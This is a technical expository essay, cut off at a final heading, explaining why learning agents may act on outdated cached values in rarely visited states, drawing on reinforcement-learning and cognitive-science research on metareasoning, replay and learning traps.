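# Why learned agents may fail to rethink outdated values in rarely visited states

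## What are cached values, and how does an agent decide whether to rethink them?

A cached value is a stored estimate of how good it is to take a particular action in a particular situation. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how animals, people and machines learn to act from reward and punishment. An agent, meaning anything that chooses actions, can save time by using a cached value instead of working out again what the action will lead to. But the world may change after the agent stores the estimate, which then stays wrong until something corrects it. The agent therefore has to decide whether to trust the stored value or rethink it. If it learns to make that decision from experience too, both the value and the decision may be least reliable in situations the agent rarely meets. It would then act on an outdated value without rethinking it.

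### Storing values and working them out

A state is the situation an agent is in when it chooses. In each state, the agent can take certain actions, which lead to further states, perhaps with some randomness. States bring reward or punishment. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Good policies are hard to find because how good an action is depends on everything that comes after it.

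Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, describe two ways of coping with this. One is to keep an internal model of which actions lead where, and to search forward through the possible futures, adding up the rewards along each path. This is deliberation. It quickly becomes expensive: with three actions in every state, looking ten steps ahead means comparing 59,049 sequences. The other way is to keep one number for each action in each state, written Q(s,a), and to adjust that number a little after every experience:

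new Q(s,a) = old Q(s,a) + α × (observed return − old Q(s,a))

Here α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The observed return is the reward just received plus the stored value of the next state, so the agent can update its values without waiting for later rewards. It then chooses the action with the largest stored value.

A cached value is a stored number that sums up past rewards without recording where they came from. Dolan and Dayan describe cached values as "divorced from the outcomes that they predict". Kool, Cushman and Gershman, in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, give the example of a blocked road. A driver who plans with a mental map can change that one road and so update every route through it, while a driver who relies on cached values has to relearn those values by driving.

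Psychologists test for this with a procedure called devaluation. They train an animal to press a lever for food, make the food unpalatable, and then let the animal press the lever again. They withhold the food during this test so that the animal cannot learn anything new from the outcome. If the animal presses less, its behaviour depends on what the food is worth now, but if it presses as much as before, it is acting from habit. In a human version that Dolan and Dayan describe, people with little training adjusted to the devaluation, but those with extensive training did not.

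An agent can also combine the two methods. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* (Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati, 2019) discusses a scheme called plan-until-habit, in which an agent simulates the future to a limited depth and uses cached values for whatever lies beyond. If those cached values are outdated, they can still distort the agent's decisions.

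### An agent that collects keys

Something has terminal value if it is worth having as an end, and instrumental value if it is worth having as a means to something else. Suppose an agent moves through rooms that contain keys and locked chests. It earns a reward for each chest it opens and nothing for the keys, but it cannot open a chest without a key. This example simplifies Keys and Chests, a maze game that *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adapted from a suggestion by Barnett. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes keys in such a game as having instrumental value but no intrinsic (terminal) value.

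A table of cached values does not record that difference. If picking up a key has reliably led to an open chest, the entry for "pick up the key" is a positive number, and so is the entry for "open the chest". Nothing in the first entry refers to chests. (Whether a trained agent comes to treat keys as ends is a further matter, though the agents in the 2021 work did collect more keys than they could use, and the language-model agent in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) picked up a useless key in 17% of its runs.)

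Now suppose that the agent makes one in 1,000 of its decisions in a rare room and the rest in common rooms. The visit frequency of a state s, written μ(s), is the share of the agent's decisions that occur in that state, so μ(rare room) = 0.001. The agent trains long enough to learn, correctly, that keys are worth picking up in every room. Then somebody replaces the locks, so the old keys open nothing and stopping to collect one wastes a step.

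In the common rooms, the agent keeps collecting keys that earn it nothing, so the stored values soon fall. In the rare room, the old value stays the same until the agent returns, which happens on average once in the next 1,000 decisions. A value like this, which was right when the agent learned it but is wrong now, is called stale.

Brief deliberation would correct the mistake, because the agent would work out that the key opens no chest and so brings no reward. This example relies on two assumptions that matter later. First, the agent stores a separate value for each room. Otherwise, what it learns in the common rooms would also correct the value in the rare one. Second, its internal model already includes the new locks. If the model still had the old locks, the agent would spend computation on deliberating and reach the same wrong answer.

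### When is thinking worth its cost?

Deliberating before every choice uses time and resources. In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin, Kolobov and colleagues imagine a Mars rover planning its next move while a sandstorm approaches. More planning usually leads to a better move, but it also uses up power, and if the rover plans for too long the storm arrives. For people and animals, the main drawback may be less visible. In *Deciding How To Decide*, Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw argue that attention and working memory can serve only one task at a time, so using them on one problem means giving up whatever they would have gained on another.

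We can naturally treat deliberation as another action, with a benefit and a downside. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces this idea to Matheson and I. J. Good, who in 1968 independently proposed choosing computations by how much they are expected to improve the decision. Researchers still treat deliberation this way, for instance in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026).

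To state the rule exactly, let Q(s,a) be the agent's present estimates and let Q′(s,a) be the estimates it would have after deliberating. If it acts now, it takes the action that looks best now. If it deliberates first, it takes the action that looks best afterwards. The value of deliberation in state s is the expected difference:

D(s) = E[max Q′(s,a)] − max Q(s,a)

Each maximum runs over the available actions, and E stands for the average over everything that deliberation might turn up. If deliberating costs c, the rule is to deliberate when D(s) > c. (Much of the literature subtracts the cost first and calls the remainder the "value of computation". Keeping gain and cost apart makes it easier to see which of the two an agent has got wrong.)

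An example adapted from Hay and colleagues shows how the rule works. An agent chooses between a certain reward of 1 and a gamble that yields 1.5 or −1.5 with equal probability. It can learn the gamble's outcome before choosing, but doing so reduces its reward by 0.2. Without looking, the agent takes the certain 1, since the gamble averages zero. If it looks first, it will switch to the gamble half the time and average 1.25 before the 0.2 is subtracted. The gain of 0.25 exceeds 0.2, so looking is worthwhile. If the certain reward were 1.2, the gain would be only 0.15, and looking would not be worthwhile. If it were 2, the gain would be zero, because nothing the agent could learn would change its choice.

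In the formal theory, the probabilities in this formula's average come from the agent's own beliefs. An agent that is certain of its stale values expects to discover nothing by deliberating, so it estimates the gain as zero. The true gain, averaged over how the world actually is, may be large. The agent can therefore follow the rule correctly and still fail to rethink outdated values.

### The regress, and the stored guess that ends it

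A more basic difficulty with the rule is that applying it takes computation. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) describe the problem in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*. An agent without the resources to find the policy π with the highest utility U(π) might try to maximise U′(π) = U(π) − C(π) instead, where C(π) is a penalty for the computation needed to evaluate the policy. But this is another maximisation over all the same policies, with its own evaluation penalty C′(π), so the problem repeats. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) calls this "Hamlet's problem": reasoning about when to stop reasoning needs its own stopping point. Lin and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of planning problems, deciding optimally when to plan is at most polynomially harder than planning. It is still harder, however, so the agent must also ration the time it spends deciding. The usual solution is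 to store a guess at whether deliberating in a given state is worth the computation, called a deliberation estimate, and to learn it from the results of past deliberation. The regress ends there because looking up the estimate takes almost no computation.

Metacontrol is the process that uses such estimates to choose between acting on cached values and deliberating. Kool and colleagues propose, with some evidence, that people do this using learned "controller values", which track how much reward planning and habit have each earned in a given task. They multiplied the rewards by five on randomly chosen trials. People planned more on those trials in a task where planning earned more than habit, but not in a similar task where it earned no more. If higher stakes alone made people plan more, the effect should have appeared in both tasks.

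Machines can also learn to estimate the value of deliberation. In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) trained a program to predict the value of a further computation from a few features, such as the gain from one more step and the gain from perfect information. In one test, the program had to decide how much evidence to gather before betting on a yes-or-no outcome. It came within 5.19% of the best possible performance at every penalty for computation they tried. Where gathering more than one piece of evidence was optimal, it beat a common shortcut by between 6.78% and 35.8%. The shortcut treats each computation as if it were the last, so it stops too early when changing a decision takes several computations. However, the test used new episodes of the task the program had trained on, where one would expect a learned estimate to do well.

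More recently, the agents in *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025) learned the expected value of a computing step from only their actions and rewards. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) concludes that a language-model agent's performance depends on both how well it decides what work is worth doing and how well it does that work.

An agent can also avoid the regress without a stored estimate. Boureau and colleagues suggest using rough proxies, so that the agent thinks harder when its choices make a large difference to the outcome and less when plentiful rewards make its time valuable. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, propose that designers look for the best whole program that a given machine can run in a given environment, rather than the best amount of thought at each decision. Neither proposal clearly helps in rare states, because an average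 reward rate mostly reflects common situations, and a program with the best average performance can still do badly in a state that hardly ever occurs.

### The argument in four premises

Alongside its cached values, the key-collecting agent can store an estimate for each room of how useful it is to deliberate there. Throughout training, deliberating only confirmed that keys were worth having, so the agent learned not to deliberate. It may therefore keep relying on an outdated value for keys in the rare room.

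1. Cached values are worst in rare states, because visits are what correct them.
2. Deliberation estimates are also worst in rare states, because the agent learns what deliberation is worth in a state by deliberating there.
3. A poorly trained deliberation estimate falls back on the answer that suits common states, and that answer is not to deliberate.
4. No independent signal warns the agent that the cached value has gone stale.

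If all four hold, the agent enters the rare room and picks up a worthless key without deliberating. This is under-deliberation, which means acting on a cached value when deliberating would have been worthwhile. It is also a joint failure, a decision where the cached value is wrong and an error in the deliberation estimate keeps the agent from reconsidering it.

The second premise is only that the deliberation estimate is unreliable, so an agent could think too much or too little in unfamiliar rooms. If it thought too much, it would waste a little time but catch the stale value. The argument therefore also needs the third premise, that the errors lean towards too little thought.

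The four premises draw on separate lines of research, and no known experiment tests them all together. Each can fail. The first fails if the agent can update a room's cached values without visiting it, as in Dyna, a 1990 architecture that updates cached values using simulated experience from an internal model. The second fails if the agent learns from features that rooms share, so that deliberating in one room teaches it about another. But an agent that learns this way could just as easily skip deliberating in the rare room because it learned not to bother in the common ones.

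The third premise depends on how the agent handles options it has rarely tried. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) reviews models of learned mental control and points out that an agent which always picks the option with the best record may permanently drop a good one after two unlucky attempts. Thompson sampling avoids this. For each option, the agent draws a random value from the range it considers plausible, then picks the option with the highest draw, so it sometimes chooses one it has rarely tried. If deliberating in the rare room is such an option, the agent will sometimes deliberate there. The fourth premise fails if the agent tracks how uncertain its cached values are and deliberates when the uncertainty is high, as in the arbitration model of Keramati and colleagues.

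## Why are cached values least reliable in rarely visited states?

A cached value can be wrong because the agent never learned it well, because the world has changed since the agent learned it, or because training in other states has overwritten it. Rare visits can make each of these problems worse in a different way, and some agents avoid one problem but run into another.

### Accuracy follows the visits

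A table with one entry per state can in principle hold the right value everywhere. Large problems have far too many states for that, so most agents compute their values from a limited set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which many states share. Neural networks work this way. With too few parameters to go round, a better estimate in one state often means a worse one in another, so the training objective has to fix how much each state's error counts. The standard objective uses visit frequency. The agent adjusts its parameters to make this sum as small as possible:

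Σ μ(s) × (true value of s − estimated value of s)²

The sum runs over all states. The weighting arises automatically when an agent learns from its own experience, because the agent gets 999 examples from the common rooms for every one from the rare room.

Suppose the key-collecting agent uses a single estimate, x, for the value of picking up a key in any room, and that a key is actually worth 1 in the common rooms and 0 in the rare one. The objective is then 0.999(1 − x)² + 0.001x², which is smallest at x = 0.999. This optimal estimate is off by 0.001 in the common rooms and by 0.999 in the rare room.

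Koller and Parr (2013), in *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs*, give a less extreme example, in which the poor estimate also leads to poor choices. Four states, numbered 0 to 3, stand in a row. The agent can move left or right, and one move in ten goes the wrong way. The two middle states give a reward of 1, so the best policy heads for the middle from either end. Koller and Parr start with an agent that always moves right, which spends 89% of its time in state 3 and about 0.1% in state 0. They fit its values with a parabola, which has three parameters for the four states, and weight each state by how often the agent visits it. The fit is good for states 2 and 3, but it ranks state 0 above state 1 when the reverse is true. Using these values, the agent switches to always moving left. The fit for that policy has the mirror-image error, so the agent switches back and continues to alternate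 between the two bad policies. When Koller and Parr weighted the four states equally, the agent reached the best policy in two rounds. They conclude that weighting by visits is suitable for predicting how the present policy will do, but not for deciding whether to change it.

In this objective, the size of an error matters as well as how often the state is visited. *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions* (2022) points out that squaring the errors puts heavy emphasis on states where the error is large. In the key example, an error in the rare room counts as much as one in the common rooms once it is about 32 times as big (the square root of 999). Favoring frequently visited states also makes sense when the goal is good average performance, and *Unsupervised Basis Function Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) deliberately gives those states more precise values.

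The same trade-off appears in research on amortised inference, where inference means working out what is probably true from evidence. A system can learn one function that maps evidence straight to an answer, instead of reasoning through every case. It then does most of the computation in advance, much as an agent does when it caches values. According to *Hybrid predictive coding*, training adjusts the function's parameters to do well on average over the dataset. *Everything Is Prediction* defines the resulting "amortization gap" as the extra loss from using one shared function rather than solving each case individually.

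That definition doesn't specify where the loss occurs. Dasgupta and colleagues argued in 2020 that it occurs in rare cases, because a function with limited capacity has to be fitted mainly to common problems. *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (2022) describes their experiment, in which people judged probabilities from a base rate (how common something is to begin with) and a piece of new evidence. Some people saw a series of problems in which the evidence was highly informative and the base rate was not. They learned in effect to ignore base rates, and then made mistakes on test problems that depended on the base rate. People trained on the reverse kind of problem made the opposite mistakes. Both groups answered the same test problems, so the difficulty of the problems cannot explain why their answers differed.

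This is good evidence that people's quick answers are fitted to the questions they usually face. It is weaker evidence for the whole premise, because the rules of probability did not change between training and test. The participants had learned some answers badly from the start, rather than learning good answers that later went out of date. The same limit applies to *Embers of autoregression*, which found that an earlier generation of language models did worse on rare tasks than on common ones.

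### Too few visits to learn from

Even an agent with a separate table entry for every state needs data from each state to estimate its values. If an action's returns vary by chance with variance σ², and the agent averages n of them, its expected squared error is σ²/n. After N decisions, the agent has visited state s about μ(s) × N times, so its expected squared error there is roughly σ²/(μ(s) × N). After 10,000 decisions, it has about 10 visits' worth of data from the rare room and 9,990 from the common rooms. Its expected squared error is 999 times as large in the rare room, and its typical error is about 32 times as large.

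Training largely removes this problem. After a million decisions, the agent has visited the rare room about 1,000 times, but an agent with a constant learning rate of 0.1 gains little accuracy after the first few dozen visits. Because it gives more weight to recent returns, its estimate never becomes more accurate than a plain average of 19 returns. After those first few dozen visits, the rare room's value is no noisier than the common rooms' values. Sampling error therefore matters mainly in states that the agent has visited only a handful of times or never.

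For states the agent has never visited, the stored value depends entirely on how the network extrapolates. *Fill in the Blanks* (2025) warns that when an agent starts from a few human demonstrations, the network may greatly overestimate values outside them, because the demonstrations cover a narrow part of the problem and are mostly successes.

### Twenty-two visits

A stale value is different, because the agent may have learned it perfectly. Let the agent keep two table entries for picking up a key, one for the common rooms and one for the rare room. Both stand at 1 when somebody replaces the locks. Keys are now worth 0 (ignoring the wasted step), and the learning rate is 0.1. Each time the agent picks up a key and gets nothing for it, the update is

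new value = old value + 0.1 × (0 − old value) = 0.9 × old value

After n visits, the share of the stale value that remains is 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below 10% at 22 visits (9.8%). The agent visits the common rooms 22 times in about 22 decisions, but it takes about 22,000 decisions to visit the rare room that often.

A faster learning rate shortens both delays without changing the ratio between them. At a rate of 0.5, the value falls by 90% within four visits, or about 4,000 decisions for the rare room. However, the agent's values become noisier, only as accurate as an average of three returns. The agent may also change its behaviour before the value has fallen by 90%, since it stops collecting keys as soon as walking past them looks better. If walking past is worth 0.5, that happens after seven visits at the original, slower rate.

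The estimate of 22 visits is also too optimistic because it assumes that the observed return is already correct. That return includes the stored value of the next state, which may be stale too. Suppose picking up the key earns no reward and takes all its value from another entry, for trying the key in the rare room's chest. The chest's entry has to fall before the key's entry can. If both start at 1 and the agent updates each of them once per visit, the share left in the key's entry after n visits is 0.9ⁿ × (1 + n/9), which takes 38 visits to fall below 10%. Longer chains of entries take even more visits.

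The calculation also assumes that the agent keeps picking up keys. It does so here because it overvalues them, and so it learns that they are worthless. If worthless keys had become valuable instead, an agent that always chose the action with the highest stored value would never pick them up, so it would not correct their stored value even in rooms it visited often.

The rare room's value is much less reliable than the common rooms' values only when the world changes often relative to the agent's visits to the rare room. After a single change, the agent makes about as many bad decisions in the rare room as in all the common rooms together, because each entry needs the same number of corrections, but those in the rare room are spread over a much longer time. If the locks change every 10,000 decisions, the agent visits the rare room about ten times between changes, and 35% of the error from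 one change remains when the next arrives. Its values for the common rooms are accurate for nearly the whole period. If the locks change once in a million decisions, the rare room's value would be badly out of date only about 2% of the time.

The gap in reliability between rarely and often visited states also depends on how the agent weights old returns. Suppose an agent weights all past returns equally and has made N decisions when the locks change. To bring the stale share of a room's returns down to 10%, it needs nine new returns for each old one. If it keeps visiting each room at the same rate, that takes another 9N decisions overall for rare and common rooms alike, so its values stay out of date equally long in both.

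### When the rooms share parameters

With separate entries, nothing that happens in the common rooms affects the rare one. With shared parameters it does. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, give a formula for how far an update in one state moves the value in another:

change in the other state's value ≈ α × k × δ

Here α is the learning rate and δ is the gap between the return the agent observed and the value it stored. The factor k measures how much the two values depend on the same parameters. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the extremes. When values are stored in a table, k is zero for any two different entries. When a single parameter represents every value, an update anywhere moves all of them equally.

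Suppose that k stays constant, scaled so that an update's effect on its own state is 1, and that it is 0.8 between the common rooms and the rare room. If somebody replaces the locks in every room, the common rooms' value soon falls from 1 to 0, and the rare room's value falls from 1 to 0.2. Because updates are shared between rooms, the agent has corrected 80% of the error in the rare room's value without going there.

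Now suppose that only the rare room gets new locks. Each visit there lowers the rare room's value, but it also lowers the common rooms' value, which was already correct. The next 999 or so decisions restore the common value and push the rare one part of the way back up. In a linear model, the share of each correction that survives is 1 − k², or 36%. The agent now needs 63 visits, or about 63,000 decisions, instead of 22 visits. If k were 1, no correction would survive, and the agent would start every visit with the same error.

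A third possibility is that the rare room's value was right and training elsewhere spoils it. If only the common rooms get new locks, the old keys still open the rare room's chest, but the agent's value for those keys has fallen to 0.2, so it may walk past. This is overwriting, which researchers usually call interference or forgetting.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this interference with two rooms, each a grid of 20 by 20 squares. In one, the agent had to get from the top left corner to the bottom right as fast as possible, and in the other it had to do the opposite. They trained a neural network agent in the first room for a third of its training, then moved it to the second. Its performance in the first room collapsed, even though its inputs always identified the room. A simpler agent, whose representation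 used separate features for each room, kept its performance in the first room while it learned the second. The collapse therefore came from the parameters that the neural network shared between the rooms.

That experiment is an extreme case, since the agent stopped visiting the first room altogether, but values can be overwritten even when visits continue. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions* (2025) cites work by Lan and colleagues showing that agents forget even within a single task. Tang and Berseth cite a study by Schaul and colleagues in which one ordinary training update changed the preferred action in about 10% of the states the agent had stored. Neither result is specific to rare states. But if a state supplies only one update in a thousand, the agent makes 999 updates for other states between that state's own updates, so its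 value is probably overwritten more than most.

How much real networks share between states depends partly on their training. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* found that agents that receive frequent rewards tend to become more like tables, with each update mostly affecting values close to the state that prompted it. Updates from the common rooms are then less likely to overwrite the rare room's value, but they also do less to correct it when it is stale, which brings back something like the original delay of 22,000 decisions.

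### Replay between visits

An agent can update a state's value between visits. It stores its experiences and learns from them again later, while it is resting or doing something else. This is called offline replay, and both artificial agents and animals do it. In rats and people, the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation, reactivates sequences of past experience.

Replaying an old experience helps with overwriting because it restores the value that other training has disturbed. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting* notes that a large store of past experiences largely masks forgetting within a task. But if the agent samples its store at random, only one experience in a thousand comes from the rare room. More seriously, those experiences date from before somebody changed the locks, so replaying them teaches the agent again that keys open chests.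 Correcting a stale value takes fresh information, so the agent has to simulate the rare room with an up-to-date model, as Dyna does. It could then correct the value with 22 simulated visits instead of 22 real ones.

The agent still has to choose which states to simulate. *Exploring replay* restates the leading proposal, which Mattar and Daw published in 2018 to explain what the hippocampus replays:

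priority = gain × need

Gain is the extra reward the agent would earn on each visit to a state if it updated an action's value there. Gain is zero unless the update changes what the agent does. Need is the number of times the agent expects to visit the state, with early visits counting for more than late ones. If correcting the key's value brings the same gain in both kinds of room, updates in the common rooms have about 999 times the priority because the agent expects to be there 999 times as often.

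The agent can still update a low-priority room. Once it has corrected its values for the common rooms, further updates there bring no gain, and the rare room moves to the front of the queue. A large enough gain can also make up for low need, for instance if a mistake in the rare room would be disastrous. The rare room goes without updates when the agent has little spare time, or when new changes in the common rooms keep filling the queue.

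The proposal also describes an ideal that real agents may only approximate, because an agent can't know the gain from an update without knowing the update's effect in advance. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* describes an agent that avoids this problem by choosing what to replay based on how often experiences occurred and how the environment is laid out. This agent learns nearly as well as Mattar and Daw's in a series of navigation tasks. But without a direct estimate of gain, an agent has less information for identifying an update that is rarely needed but very valuable.

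In another approach, prioritised sweeping, when an outcome differs from what the agent predicted, the agent updates the states that could have led there. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, which linked people's replay during rest to their ability to change their plans, considers this as an account of how the brain chooses what to replay. These updates are prioritised without regard to how often the agent will return to a state, but they still would not help much in the key example. When a key fails in a common room, the agent has reason to revise the steps that led to that chest, and the rare room is not among them.

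Some evidence from people, however, suggests that replay can favor rarely visited states. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found that before a choice, people replayed possible future paths more when planning was more useful, which is consistent with replay serving decisions. After they learned the outcome, with no choice immediately ahead, they replayed more of the paths they had visited less in the recent past. Need alone would not predict that. If brains favor neglected paths in this way, rare states get more replay than the formula predicts. But Wimmer and colleagues interpret this replay as preserving memories, and a preserved memory can be out of date. Such replay would protect the rare room's value from being overwritten, but would not update it to account for the locks.

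Need is highest when the agent enters the rare room. The agent can then deliberate by simulating the consequences of picking up a key, but whether it does depends on its deliberation estimate, which also gets little feedback. Deliberation has a lasting effect only if the agent stores the result. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) observes that when a language model thinks through a counting problem, its weights (the parameters that training sets) don't change, so it has to count again on every trial. An agent built like that could work out in the rare room that the key is useless, walk past it, and return 1,000 decisions later with the old value unchanged.

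## Why is the decision to rethink learned even less well in those states?

An agent can correct a cached value by acting on it and seeing what happens, but it can learn the value of deliberating in a state only by deliberating there. If the key-collecting agent seldom deliberates in the rare room, it has even less evidence about the value of deliberating than about the value of keys. If it underestimates the value of deliberating, it stops gathering the evidence that would raise its estimate.

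### How an agent learns what deliberation is worth

The agent first notes which action it would take without thinking, a. It then deliberates and finds the action that now looks best, a′. Its gain from deliberating is

g = Q′(s,a′) − Q′(s,a)

Both terms use the estimates from after deliberation, which matters when the old ones are outdated. Suppose the cached value of picking up a key is 1, but the key is now worth 0 and walking past is worth 0.5. After deliberating, the agent walks past, for a gain of 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. If it subtracted its old estimate for the key instead, it would get 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and learn that deliberating makes things worse, even though deliberating prevented a mistake. *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?* (He, Jain and Lieder, 2022) uses the correct comparison as an internal reward for useful thinking in some of its models of how people learn to plan.

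The agent can keep a running estimate of this gain for each state, written D̂(s), and update it in the same way as a cached value:

new D̂(s) = old D̂(s) + α × (g − old D̂(s))

The agent deliberates when its estimate D̂(s) is greater than the cost. An agent that keeps a separate estimate for every state has no data for a state where it has never deliberated. In *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, Lieder and Griffiths propose that people instead use features of the problem to predict how well a way of thinking will work.

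Lieder, Shenhav and colleagues (2018), in *Rational metareasoning and the plasticity of cognitive control*, apply this idea to mental control, the effort of overriding an automatic response such as a habit. They call their model the Learned Value of Control. Researchers who apply the same approach to planning call it the Learned Value of Computation. For one kind of control with intensity d, the model's prediction is

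predicted value = w₀ + Σ wₖfₖ(s) + v₀d + Σ vₖfₖ(s)d − cost(d) − w_T × T

Here fₖ(s) is the k-th feature of the situation, T is the time taken to respond, and the w's and v's are learned weights. The first two terms describe how good the situation is whatever the agent does, so they don't affect its choice. The weight v₀ is the general value of control, and each vₖ is how much that value changes when feature k is present. For an agent that either deliberates (d = 1) or doesn't (d = 0), the deliberation estimate is v₀ + Σ vₖfₖ(s), which the agent weighs against the extra effort and time.

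After each choice, the agent observes how good the outcome was, minus the cost of the control it used, and revises its weights by Bayes' rule:

P(weights | first t experiences) ∝ P(weights | first t − 1 experiences) × P(experience t | weights)

To choose an intensity, it uses a variant of Thompson sampling that averages a few draws of the weights (two in the simulations).

The model reproduces the main results of five experiments on attention and control. In one, people looked for a target that always appeared inside a circle of a certain color, until the experimenters began placing it in any of the circles. The model wasn't fitted to people's data, but it predicted how quickly they would learn. Once the color no longer predicted the target's location, however, people dropped the old strategy faster than the model did. The model's learning rule assumes that the world doesn't change, so it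 gives old evidence as much weight as new evidence. This is the slowest case described in the previous section. Lieder and colleagues suggest adding a mechanism that speeds up learning when the agent detects a change.

People do learn how much to plan. In an experiment by He and colleagues, 208 people guided a spider through a maze where every location hid a gain or loss. They could click on a location to reveal its amount, for a price, so the number of clicks measured how much they planned. When the amounts ranged from −1,000 to 100, people clicked more and more over 35 rounds, averaging about 5.6 clicks a round. When the amounts ranged only from −6 to 6, people clicked less and less, averaging 2.6 clicks at the low price and 0.6 at the high one. The analysis left out 15 people who never clicked. Someone who never clicks can't learn what clicking is worth, though with such small amounts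 at stake, never clicking may also have been sensible.

### Feedback only from deliberating

Visits to state s make up a share μ(s) of all decisions. If the agent always takes the same action in s, it updates that action's cached value on every visit. It updates the deliberation estimate only when it deliberates, which happens with probability p(s) on each visit, and therefore on only a share μ(s) × p(s) of all decisions.

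Suppose somebody starts swapping the rare room's locks between visits, so that the key works half the time. Without deliberating, the agent averages 0.5 whether it picks up the key or walks past. If it deliberates with an up-to-date model, it picks up the key when the key works and otherwise walks past, which averages 0.75, so deliberating in the rare room is now worth 0.25.

The agent's estimate of the gain from deliberating starts at zero, because deliberating never helped before. At a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate needs 22 updates on average to move 90% of the way to the new value, the same number as a cached value. If the agent deliberates on 5% of its visits to the state, 22 updates take about 440 visits. If it visits the state once every 1,000 decisions, that is 440,000 decisions, compared with 22,000 for the cached value in the earlier example.

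The agent can begin deliberating regularly before its estimate is that accurate. If the penalty for deliberating is 0.1, the estimate only has to rise above 0.1, which takes about five updates. But if the agent deliberates on 5% of visits despite its low estimate, those five updates take about 100 visits, or 100,000 decisions. An agent that always followed its estimate would never deliberate in the rare room, so it would never learn that deliberating had become worthwhile.

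After a single change of locks, the agent learns even less about deliberation. In the earlier example, it stopped picking up the useless key after seven visits. If it deliberates on 5% of visits, there is only a 30% chance that it deliberates during any of those seven. After that, it already walks past the key, so deliberating would confirm its choice and bring no gain. The agent corrects its cached value by making the mistake seven times, but its estimate of the gain from deliberating probably stays at zero, so it is no more likely to deliberate after the next change.

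In the Learned Value of Control model, an agent that visits a state without deliberating still learns how well it does without control, but not how much better it would have done with it. People may not store an estimate of the gain from deliberating at all. When He and colleagues compared models of how their participants learned, 137 of 193 people were fitted better by a model that directly adjusts the tendency to plan, strengthening choices that were followed by good outcomes.

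This kind of learning is also slow when the agent seldom deliberates. In its simplest form, with only two options, the average change in the agent's preference for deliberating is proportional to p × (1 − p) × (average result with deliberation − average result without), where p is the probability that the agent deliberates. The factor p × (1 − p) is 0.25 when the agent deliberates on half of its visits, but 0.0475 when it deliberates on 5% of them. Learning is then about five times slower per visit, and the rare room still gets only one visit in a thousand.

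### How an early mistake can last

Besides being slow to notice that deliberation has become worthwhile, an agent can be wrong from the start through bad luck. Suppose deliberating in a room reveals an improvement worth 1 on one visit in five, and nothing on the others. The average gain is 0.2, which is more than the 0.1 penalty for deliberating. An agent that judges deliberation by its first three attempts has a 51% chance of finding no improvement and concluding that deliberating is not worthwhile. If it then deliberates on only 5% of visits, its next attempt comes about 20 decisions later for a common room and about 20,000 decisions later for the rare one.

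The opposite mistake corrects itself, because an agent that overestimates the value of deliberation keeps deliberating and discovers that it gains little. More generally, learners return to options they think well of, so they correct their overestimates, but they avoid options they think badly of and never correct their underestimates. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this asymmetry the hot stove effect and propose it as a reason why people and organisations seem averse to risk and change. Denrell later proves, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, that the bias remains even when learners choose options they think badly of less often instead of avoiding them entirely. Occasional deliberation therefore helps the agent recover from a low estimate, but does not remove the bias.

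Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, use the term "learning trap" for a false belief that remains stable despite extensive experience. They had demonstrated one in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (2015). In that experiment, 101 people played beekeepers who decided whether to harvest honey from each hive. The bees differed in four ways, such as the number of legs and the pattern on the body, and were dangerous only if they had a particular combination of two features. Harvesting earned 2 cents from a friendly hive and lost 10 cents at a dangerous one. About half of the participants found out what was in every hive, while the rest found out only about the hives they harvested.

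In a later test without feedback, people who had learned about every hive made the right choice 81.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the others. The second group relied more on a single feature. Someone who avoided all striped bees, for example, would also avoid the friendly striped ones, and so never discover the mistake.

Rich and Gureckis also simulated the task to find out whether the trap came from having less feedback or from choosing where to get it. In one version, the simulated learner got feedback only when it approached. In another, it got feedback equally often but on random trials, and no trap formed. Rare visits alone therefore make learning slow and estimates noisy, but the lasting bias comes from using the estimate to decide when to collect more evidence.

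Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025) then varied people's early experience in *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*. With feedback on every trial and the bees in random order, 5.3% of people were using a one-feature rule at the end. With feedback only after approaching, 21.3% were. When people also met dangerous bees early on, before they had seen every kind of safe bee, the figure rose to 42.7%, even though everyone had 96 trials to learn. They also cite two studies in which people in such traps often failed to notice changes in the rewards, the kind of change that makes cached values stale.

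General success may make traps more likely. *The road not taken* describes an experiment by Harris and colleagues in which people drew from two identical options, one of which looked better at first only because people saw it more often. When three draws in four brought a reward, people settled on a favorite early and kept their false impression, but when only one in four did, they sampled the options more evenly and corrected it. An agent whose cached values work well in most rooms may likewise have little reason to try deliberating.

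In all these experiments, people chose between bees or other options, not between thinking and acting on habit, so applying the results to deliberation is an inference. Learners also don't always fall into the trap. In the 2015 experiment, people who could learn only by harvesting did so more at the start than those who saw every outcome, which suggests that they were willing to risk bad outcomes for information. Rich and Gureckis note that the simplest version of the hot stove effect, with a single uncertain option, has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory.

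### What the estimate falls back on

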